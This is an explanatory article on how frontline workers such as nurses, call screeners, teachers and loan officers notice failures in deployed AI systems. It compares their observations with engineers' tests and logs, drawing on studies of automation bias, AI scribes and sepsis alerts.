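# Using frontline workers to find failures in deployed AI systems

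## Why daily operations reveal failures that engineers miss

Hospitals, banks, schools and restaurants now use AI systems in their ordinary work to flag sick patients, decide on loans, score essays or assign shifts. The organisation that uses such a system is its deployer, and whoever builds or sells it is the supplier. Engineers at both test the system before release and monitor it afterwards, but frontline workers are the first to notice some failures. Frontline workers are the people who do or directly supervise the daily work in which the deployer uses the system, or whose results the system affects. Collecting and checking what they notice is one way to find faults in a system already in use, but it is useful only if they see things that tests and monitoring miss.

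A case from St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, suggests that daily operations can reveal failures that engineers miss. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts it from the memory of Adam Hart, a nurse there for 14 years. A few years ago, Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to proceed because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure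 without adding volume.

Hart, the charge nurse and the physician are all frontline workers in the sense used here. They experienced a near miss, an error that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it in time, as happened here, or by luck. As far as anyone can tell, it was a single error, whereas a failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong under identifiable conditions. The possible failure mode here is that a sepsis alert for a dialysis patient leads to an order for more fluid than the patient can clear. Confirming it would require finding other dialysis patients with alerts and checking what followed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the event as *Incident 1374* (2026). The entry is based on one article, lists the developer as unknown, and uses the article's date in place of the event's. The hospital would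 not comment on the case.

The alert may have been correct, since low blood pressure is a sign of sepsis and Scientific American does not report the woman's final diagnosis. If she had sepsis, the model was right and the failure was in the step from alert to fluids, which a test of the model's accuracy does not cover. Hart was present at that step, and his position differed from an engineer's in four ways, each supported by separate evidence.

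### Workers have information the model does not receive

Most clinical models work from the electronic medical record. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the record leaves out how a patient walks or answers questions, which doctors and nurses notice without effort.

A doctor's impressions could be mostly noise, so we need evidence that the extra information they provide is useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that uses the inputs to a risk score (X), the doctor's decision (Ŷ) and the eventual outcome (Y). If doctors know nothing useful beyond X, then Y and Ŷ are independent given X. This means that among patients with the same inputs, the doctor's decision does not help predict who will do badly.

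The researchers applied this method to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine characteristics, including haemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine characteristics, swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair, and counted how often the swap made the decisions worse. The swap made a difference in only 44 of 1,000 pairs, those where the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

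The same doctors were less accurate overall than a crude rule. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, against 60% for simply admitting everyone with a score above 1, and the rule caught nearly as many of the patients who needed care (98% against 99%). The doctors admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% turned out to need it. So workers can have information that a tool lacks and still do worse than the tool on average. There are two reasons for caution. The tool uses only nine inputs, and a model with access to the whole record would presumably close part of this information gap. Admission can also influence the outcome, because a patient in a hospital bed is easier to treat urgently. Alur and colleagues list this as a limitation, but the problem is smaller because they count readmissions and because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment.

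Workers can clearly explain some of what they know. In 2023 UC Davis Health gave patients on its bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor, the BioButton, that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses heard that it could help detect haemorrhagic strokes early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, objected that those three signs change late in such a stroke. The early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty rousing the patient, and the sensor measured none of them. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

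Beebe also describes a feeling, harder for her to put into words, that a patient is not right, perhaps from the look or touch of the skin. This is tacit knowledge, know-how that a person uses reliably but has not put into words. The standard account comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to say how they keep their balance. He argues that we rely on many particulars while attending to the whole they make up, and that a particular loses its meaning if we fix our whole attention on it. If he is right, an engineer cannot just ask a nurse for a list of cues and add them to the model as inputs. The nurse's feeling could still be wrong, however. One attraction of the swapping test is that it can check a judgement nobody is able to explain, because it needs only the tool's inputs,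 the doctors' decisions and the outcomes.

### Workers see what happens after the output

Frontline workers often begin work on a case after the system has produced a score, a flag or a refusal, which is usually the last thing the system does with it.

Massachusetts uses AI to score the essays in its state school tests, the MCAS. In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays. The district's assistant superintendent reread three essays. Two scores were off by a point or two, and the third essay, which had received zero out of seven, deserved a six. As Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the state education department traced the problem to a temporary technical fault that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays.

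As a check, the state already had people score 10% of the essays a second time. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores. The check most likely missed them because 140 bad scores among 75,000 were hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between scorers, though the fault may instead have occurred after the check. A teacher sees far fewer essays but knows roughly what each pupil can write, so a zero for a competent essay stands out.

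In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems daily, including five at banks where software approves or refuses loans and staff tell customers the decision. One loan officer described a customer who had referred a friend in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologize. This may not have been an error, since the two files could have differed in ways the officer did not know about, but only someone who had met both customers would have thought to question the result.

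### Workers know the work as done

Designers have to picture the job they are designing for. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, calls the job as designers and managers describe it "work as imagined" and the job as people actually carry it out "work as done." People who plan their own day quickly notice when the plan does not fit and change it. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) argues that those who plan other people's work, from another place and at another time, get little of this feedback and must rely on incomplete and partly outdated information.

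St. Rose provides both versions. A hospital spokesperson described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of staff, which is the work as imagined. In Hart's account a flag on a screen became an order, and a clinical objection came across as defiance. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, the intensive care nurse Elven Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Engineers could measure that rate much better than Mitchell can. What he adds is that policy obliges bedside staff to check every alert, and that this takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. (Kaiser says that it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously.)

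The anthropologist Lucy Suchman found an early version of the problem at Xerox, using videotapes of first-time users of a photocopier with a built-in help system. The machine inferred a plan from the actions it could detect, then interpreted everything the user did next in light of that plan. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) contrasts the view that people act by carrying out plans with the view that they respond to the situation they are in, and that plans are derived from that activity. In an interview passage reproduced in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman blames the system's "limited access to what people were actually doing".

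The logs of a modern AI system have a similar limit. They can record an override, which is a worker's decision to reject or change the system's output, but they seldom record the reason for it, such as a catheter the worker had just noticed.

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* that health care mostly goes well because staff keep adjusting their work to current conditions. If so, staff who compensate for a bad system also make its failures harder to detect from a distance. After Hart refused and the physician changed the treatment, the overload he feared did not happen, so there was no injury to record in an outcome report. A restaurant worker interviewed by Lee and colleagues described a milder case, in which the crew follow the automated schedule for a while after someone comes to check, then drift back to their own arrangement. A manager who judged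 the schedule by how well those shifts ran would partly be judging the crew's own plan.

The workers' way is not necessarily the right one. A supply chain analyst in the same study complained that people who ignore the system's output cause trouble for everyone who depends on it. Hollnagel treats the differences between the two versions of the work as a source of information, and rejects the question of which version is correct.

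### Workers meet the local and rare cases

Two bankers interviewed by Lee and colleagues had seen cases where they thought the lending system failed to consider that a customer had gone bankrupt because of a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. The software gave them little means of recording the exception. Such cases are a small share of all loans, and after a flood they may be concentrated in a few branches.

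A test can miss failures that affect only a small group of patients. Suppose that one sepsis alert in 200 concerns a dialysis patient and that the system responds wrongly to every one of these. A test on 1,000 past alerts will include about five of them, so a system that gets everything else right will score about 99.5%. Nobody is likely to investigate five errors in a result that good unless someone has already thought to check dialysis patients separately.

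A nurse who handles ten alerts a week will see such a patient about once every five months. The first will seem like an oddity, and the nurse may not recall it when the second appears. A department of 50 such nurses will see two or three a week. Together, workers see more rare cases than any test set is likely to contain, but each worker has seen only one or two.

### What engineers see and workers cannot

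EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking for Safety*, guidance from Europe's air traffic management organisation, starts from the principle that the people who do the work are the specialists in it. That seems right, but knowing the work does not make them specialists in the AI system.

Before release, engineers run the system on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers, and reduce the results to a few average scores. After release, they have logs of inputs and outputs, and dashboards that add them up. These methods lose detail about individual cases, but they produce totals and comparisons, which are the only way to see some failures. The Lowell teacher could tell that a few scores were wrong, but only people with the scoring records could discover that the fault affected about 1,400 essays in 145 districts, and what had caused it.

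The benefits of an AI system can be just as hard for frontline workers to see. *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU*, from the Colorado hospital group UCHealth, reports that the group's AI-assisted sepsis programme cut the time to fluids from 96 minutes to 19 and the time to antibiotics from 94 minutes to 45. UCHealth estimates that these and other measures save 211 lives a year. These figures are the group's own and reflect the whole programme, including its staff, so they are weak evidence of what the model contributes by itself. But no nurse could have observed those lives being saved, because a patient who survives thanks to faster treatment looks the same as one who would have survived anyway. A nurse who remembers only the false alarms could sincerely advise the hospital to switch off a useful system.

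The same figures show how a dashboard can mislead. A hospital that measured its sepsis programme by minutes to fluids would have counted Hart's refusal as a delay.

Engineers are also better placed to find silent failures, such as an alert that never comes. A nurse has nothing to react to, but someone who can match the alert log against later diagnoses can list the patients the system missed. Workers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of output, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. When they do notice a problem, the low standing of some occupations can keep their warnings from reaching anyone able to act.

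### A study of incidents at work

Most of the evidence so far comes from single cases and small samples. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), written for the computing fairness and accountability conference FAccT, attempts a larger study. It reports that 83% of workplace AI incidents stem from a mismatch between the system and what workers wanted, and that 74% of the mismatched tasks trace back to developers. These figures are weaker support for listening to workers than they appear to be.

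The researchers used a language model, GPT-5, to pick out workplace incidents from the AI Incident Database and match them to a list of 171 job tasks. Separately, they surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about how an AI system should perform those tasks, using twelve pairs of opposite traits such as fast or explainable, and imaginative or practical. GPT-5 then read the news coverage of each incident and judged, for each trait, whether the system had shown the opposite of what the worker needed and whether the incident would have been avoided if it hadn't. An incident counted as a mismatch if GPT-5 judged both to be true and the surveyed workers had preferred the trait the system lacked.

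The paper's abstract gives a count of 1,524 incident reports, which doesn't match any number in the body. The body starts with 1,256 incidents, covered by 6,163 news items. Of those incidents, 286 happened at work and 214 matched a task on the list. The 83% is 179 of those 214. The 73.6% is a share of task occurrences rather than incidents, because one incident can involve several tasks. The paper attributes 293 of 378 mismatched occurrences to developers, which is 77.5%, but it reports 73.6%.

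A bigger problem is that the definition of a mismatch is too broad. The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of the mismatched occurrences, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it "precise". The instructions to GPT-5 define basic as fast and simple even if less perfect, and precise as highly skilled. Almost any AI error fits that description, and few workers would ask for less skill. A mismatch on just one of twelve pairs of traits was enough to qualify, so a high percentage was close to guaranteed. The researchers checked the model's answers on 100 incidents and agreed closely with them (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were checking its reading of news stories, which cannot establish what caused an incident.

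The 197 developers surveyed were American software and data staff who said what they would prefer for a given task. They had not built the systems that failed. When their average answer differed from the workers' by more than half a point on a five-point scale, the study treated the developers of the real system as possibly responsible. The survey supports a narrower finding, that people who build software lean towards speed on some tasks where the people who do the job want an explanation. In human resources, for example, the surveyed workers wanted explainable systems for analysing employment data, while the developers put more weight on fast ones.

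The choice of source matters too, because the database consists mostly of events that made the news, with a bias towards the United States, as De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge. Near misses that a worker quietly corrected rarely make the news. Hart's near miss entered the database because a magazine had published his account, but not until February 2026, some years after the event and three months after the study stopped collecting data.

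## Which AI errors workers catch and which they miss

Workers who have information that the AI system lacks may not use it to catch an error. They are fairly good at catching errors when an output conflicts with other information they can see. They are bad at it when the case is hard and the wrong answer is plausible, and they are unlikely to notice when the system fails to issue an alert. Some of the best evidence that workers can catch errors in real decisions comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania.

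### Correcting cases without discovering the fault

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate, or "screen in", the case. In August 2016 the county began showing call workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from administrative records such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history. If the predicted risk of a child's placement outside the home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

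Some of the scores were wrong because a software fault sometimes made live database queries return zero where the records contained something else. The model could therefore treat a family with a long history as having none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, since deliberately showing call workers wrong scores would be unethical. They recalculated each family's correct score and compared it with the one on the worker's screen. Their data covered 11,802 referrals in which the worker was free to decide, and most of the errors were small.

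Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. If they had only followed the displayed score, they would have treated both groups alike. The screening workers seem to have been right to treat them differently, because the social workers who visited the families accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

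Workers were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They resisted wrong mandatory labels to some extent, screening in 57% of those cases for investigation, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. Some of the investigations of mislabelled families may have been justified on other grounds, since workers screened in about 45% of cases overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected scores that were too high but below the top of the scale. The researchers do not explain why workers were worse at catching these errors. Perhaps a worker who is unsure would rather order an unnecessary visit than miss a child in danger.

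Workers could correct individual cases without discovering the fault. A call worker who saw a score of 12, read a worrying file and screened the family in corrected one case. Discovering the fault meant realising that many scores were too low for the same reason, which was hard to see from the workers' screens because they showed a score without the inputs behind it. The county also expected workers to disagree with correct scores at times, because the model did not cover everything that matters to the decision, including what the caller had just said. An override prompted by a wrong score therefore looked like ordinary professional judgement, both to the worker and to anyone reading the log.

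De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions, so their explanations for the result are informed guesses. They give most weight to the workers' access to the original records, where the family's history was correct even when the model's copy was wrong. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records without a score. The researchers think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not detect it. But the researchers add that workers might instead have trusted a neat summary of the inputs, stopped opening the file, and corrected fewer cases.

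### Plausible errors in hard cases

A randomised study of clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), had a much less encouraging result. It tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

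Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from an ordinary model for three of the six patients and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia.

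The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map explaining which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. The map could show that a biased model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an older patient. The biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw the heat maps. The difference of about two points between the groups could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ranged from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with the heat maps.

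These clinicians had both advantages that De-Arteaga and colleagues credit in Allegheny. They could see the original evidence, and they had trained to make the diagnosis without this model. These advantages are therefore not enough by themselves. The type of error probably matters more. In Allegheny, a low score could conflict with a plain fact in the file, such as several earlier referrals. In the hospital cases, the biased model suggested a common illness that the patient might well have had, and the clinicians were often already unsure.

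The two studies also have opposite weaknesses. Jabbour and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so the biased predictions almost certainly caused the drop, but no patient's life depended on the answers, and people may take more care at work. The Allegheny decisions were real, but the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

Experience only partly protects workers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% and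 the least experienced radiologists' from 79.7% to 19.8%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is probably far above what a hospital would tolerate for long, so these figures show how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, not how often they would receive them in practice.

These are cases of automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that this bias grows as outputs become harder to check, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a 2026 interview study, a consultant surgeon said colleagues' errors are easier to catch because a junior doctor who is wrong usually gives a clue, such as forgetting to ask a question or sounding doubtful. An AI system can present a wrong answer with the same assurance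 as a right one, a concern raised by 17 of the 22 people interviewed.

Warnings about unreliable AI advice can help workers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who saw only the advice. The ratings were an average from three other language models, so the physicians did better partly because a separate check had shown them which recommendations to doubt. The warnings would presumably help less with an error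 that all the models make.

Programme managers can therefore infer very little about errors of this type from a lack of complaints. If a system gives plausible but wrong advice about older patients, staff may well follow it without disagreeing and so have nothing to report.

### Errors and omissions in written drafts

Many AI systems now draft text for a worker to approve, which makes the worker the last check before the text reaches a patient or a file. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates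 reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors.

Reviewing drafts is still worthwhile. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A clinician who remembers the visit can object to a false statement on the page, but a note that leaves out an allergy still reads perfectly well.

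Omissions may also be more common than invented content. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from experiments with AI-written notes. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. If those proportions hold in practice, a deployer that waits for corrections will hear mostly about invented content, the less frequent error.

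Asking about omissions directly may help. In a two-month pilot in 2024, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed 356 AI-drafted notes with a form that listed accidental omissions separately from accidental inclusions, invented content and bias. But a physician who has forgotten a remark from the visit will need a recording or transcript to discover that the note left it out.

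### Whether workers keep the skill to disagree

The Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after the tool arrives would do as well. Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. Researchers can check how well the doctor performs when the software is off.

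Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, and Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop may mean that the doctors had come to depend on the software. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre UK that they may instead have been busier, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods (republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou adds that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

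A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% when it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after removal was about the same as the rate before AI. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, at 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

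The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That recovery would not help a deployer that intends to keep the system on, since its workers would still be using AI, as the Polish doctors were. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

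Even those less experienced doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Neither study followed people who had never done the job without AI or tested whether doctors could recognise the software's mistakes. Staff who trained with a system already in use may not correct it as the Allegheny workers did.

### Alerts that never come

Workers notice false alarms because they have to answer them, but too many can hide a real emergency. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) mentions a new AI program for patient monitoring that overwhelmed staff with notifications and reportedly delayed their discovery of an urgent finding. Silent failures are even harder to catch, because workers usually learn of them only through their consequences.

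Co-workers at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, noticed the effects of drug theft that the hospital's AI-based software had missed. The software, Sentri7, is meant to detect signs that staff are stealing drugs. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes the case, based on a state nursing board order. Around the end of June 2025, co-workers in the surgery centre saw a nurse anaesthetist slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test and lost his job. He later admitted that he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations since March, at first once or twice a week and eventually every day. When the hospital audited his records, it found about five instances in which Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, along with other discrepancies that it should have flagged.

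The cause is disputed. Terri Vidals, the founder of Rxpert Solutions, suspects user error, because detecting this kind of theft is one of the software's most basic functions. Wolters Kluwer, the supplier, would not discuss the case but said it remained "confident in our software". According to the board's order, Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, said the software has no such phase because it trains on nine to twelve months of past data when a hospital installs it.

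Jacob Smith, the pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, has found that this kind of software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. If that explains Erlanger's problem, other hospitals probably have it too. Alternatively, the records may have contained little for the software to find, since a nurse who writes that leftover fentanyl was thrown away, and then takes it, leaves records that agree with each other.

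The co-workers had noticed a sick colleague, and only the audit connected him to the software. A thief who sold the drugs instead of using them might have shown no symptoms. Tests before purchase can also overlook thieves whom nobody has noticed. In a 2022 study whose main author then worked for the software's owner, the program found all 22 nurses who hospitals already knew had stolen drugs, in some cases more than a year before people did. But a test on known thieves cannot measure how many others both the staff and the software have missed.

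A nurse in Pennsylvania caught a silent failure much faster. It occurred in an ordinary pager system with no AI, but any system that is supposed to raise an alarm can have the same problem. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority recounts that the nurse had a patient with an irregular heartbeat whose monitor should have been setting off her pager. The pager had worked when her shift began at 7 p.m., but by about 10 p.m. she realised that the alarms were not reaching her. She sent herself a test page, which did not arrive, then tested the other nurses' pagers on the unit and found that none worked. She posted a nurse at the central monitor to watch every patient and alerted the nursing supervisor. The fault affected the whole hospital, and no other unit had noticed. Engineers restored the alarms by 12:30 a.m.

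This nurse had a reason to expect an alarm that evening, so its absence was strange, whereas the staff at Erlanger had no reason to expect a theft alert on any particular day. Unlike them, she could also check her suspicion quickly, by sending test cases through the live system by hand. A deployer can do the same at regular intervals. Test cases will reveal an outage, but they are less likely to reveal that the system misses one kind of patient. To find that, someone has to compare the alert log with what later happened to the patients.

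Workers may also see harm without knowing that an AI system was involved. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority found very few reports in its state database that described AI as a cause of harm. It suspects the true number is higher, partly because staff do not always know that a device uses AI.

### Rare failures and the need to pool observations

Suppose a system fails in one case out of 500 and a worker handles 20 cases a day. The worker will encounter the failure about once every 25 working days. If 40 workers do the same job, they handle 800 cases a day and encounter the failure 1.6 times a day.

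At 1.6 failures a day, the group will encounter about 40 over 25 working days. By chance alone, around 15 workers will encounter none, another 15 will encounter one, and only ten or eleven will encounter two or more. Nobody will see the pattern unless the workers' observations are collected in one place, with enough detail for someone to recognise that they describe the same problem.

This calculation assumes that workers recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise one in four, each worker will notice the failure about once in 100 working days, but the group of 40 will still notice it twice a week. Pooling can therefore make up for quite poor detection, but not if all 40 workers accept the same plausible error, because then nobody will report it.

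### Which failures need another instrument

Deployers can reasonably rely on workers to notice only obvious conflicts and false alarms, and someone still has to collect what the workers notice. Finding other failures requires another method, such as checking a sample of the outputs that workers accepted. None of these studies compared the types of failure directly, so the entries below are inferences from the evidence above.

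| Type of failure | Who is likely to notice | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output conflicts with the file or with what the worker can see | The worker on the case, who may correct it without suspecting a fault | A record of why workers disagreed, and someone who compares the reasons across cases |
| False alarms | The staff who have to answer them | A count of all alerts, and a check of which ones turned out to be justified |
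| Plausible wrong advice in a hard case | A minority of workers, more often experienced ones | Comparison of the advice with later outcomes, separately for groups such as older patients |
| A false statement in a written draft | The person who was present at the event, if they read closely | A second reader for a sample of approved drafts |
| An omission from a written draft | Often nobody, or the patient later on | Comparison with a recording or transcript, and a review form that asks about omissions |
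| An outage that stops all alerts | A worker who has reason to expect one | Regular test cases sent through the live system |
| A missed alert in a single case | Colleagues who see the consequence, perhaps months later | Comparison of the alert log with later diagnoses, audits or losses |
| A rare failure under particular conditions | Many workers, once or twice each | Pooled observations with enough detail to match them |
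| A small error spread over thousands of cases | Nobody in the course of daily work | Statistical checks by people with access to all the records |

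## Choosing whom to involve and drawing out what they know

Before pooling workers' observations, a deployer has to decide whose to collect. Relying on volunteers gives a lopsided picture, as Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*. They studied comments that doctors at a large American hospital system sent about an AI scribe, a program that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Over 16 months, 415 of the 470 physicians who used it sent no comments. The other 55 sent 467, and one person sent 151 of those. Comments about sleep medicine formed the second-largest group of safety complaints, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. A manager who looked only at the totals might conclude that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine, when that specialist may simply have been more diligent about reporting problems.

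The 415 who stayed silent had probably seen errors too. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in drafts from three scribes already in use and found at least one in 31.3% of 565 notes. Language models did much of the work of finding and checking these errors, and the hospital's scribe may have made more or fewer errors than these three. But the average physician in the hospital study had used the scribe for more than 100 visits, so few can have seen no errors. As Dai and colleagues point out, doctors may correct an error without reporting it.

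### Choosing a varied group

A programme manager has to approach workers, and should choose people whose positions let them see different things. Night staff may meet faults that the day shift never sees, and sites can differ in equipment, patients or internet connection. Workers who did the job before the system arrived can compare working with and without it. Newer workers can show how someone who has never worked without the system responds to a bad suggestion.

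The people who deal with the effects of an AI system's errors are easy to forget because they may never use the system themselves. For an AI scribe, they include the nurse who answers a patient's call about a dose and the pharmacist who questions a prescription. In Allegheny County, the social workers who visited families learned things about the wrongly scored cases that the call workers could not see.

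Seniority is a poor guide to expertise. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, warn that rank and years of service do not always match performance, that senior people are often too busy to take part, and that the best-qualified person may dislike talking about the work. One remedy is to ask colleagues whom they turn to. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, an interview study of ten specialists, required participants to have board certification, five years of full-time practice, and peers who had identified them as experts.

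Enthusiasts are the easiest people to recruit, but they may be so used to working around a fault that they no longer mention it. The hospital's scribe was optional, so any survey of its users would have missed the doctors who never wanted it. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025), a study of language models for clinical notes, avoided this problem by interviewing ten clinicians who had joined a pilot and ten who had not. A deployer can also look for people who tried the system and stopped.

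Asking only managers creates a different problem, because they may not know what frontline staff learn from daily use. In Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues' *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), a Finnish children's hospital assessed the risks of eight processes, and the person in charge of each unit or process decided whether to hold an assessment and whom to invite. The team that assessed smart infusion pumps consisted of two assistant nurse managers, a nurse manager and the researcher who led the sessions, with no staff nurse. The managers may well have used the pumps, but a nurse who silences their alarms all night could have told them things they had no occasion to learn.

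For an AI scribe used in two clinics, a dozen people might be enough at first. They could include frequent users, doctors who stopped using it, nurses, a receptionist and a pharmacist, drawn from both clinics and including people who work the evening sessions. If the last few people are still describing new failures, the group is too small.

### Why organisations overlook low-status workers

*AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers of the Allegheny tool consulted social work academics but asked call workers for their views only once the model was built. They did so mostly through surveys that checked whether the workers had understood their training. The model predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home within two years, but the workers' training and the law required them to judge immediate danger. A call worker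 could have pointed out this conflict before anyone built the model.

Kawakami and colleagues argue that such failures are especially likely in occupations that people have long dismissed as "women's work". They describe a loop with six elements:

- **Expertise misunderstanding:** decision-makers have a poor grasp of what the workers know and do.
- **Managerial over worker needs:** the tool serves the organisation's targets at the workers' expense.
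- **Design exclusion:** designers leave workers out, or treat their views as secondary.
- **Inappropriate evaluation:** the tests favour the AI system and put the workers at a disadvantage.
- **Forced use:** workers have no power to refuse the tool.
- **Unwarranted blame:** workers take the blame when it fails.

Each element makes the others more likely. Managers who blame workers for a bad tool, for example, have even less reason to consult them about the next one.

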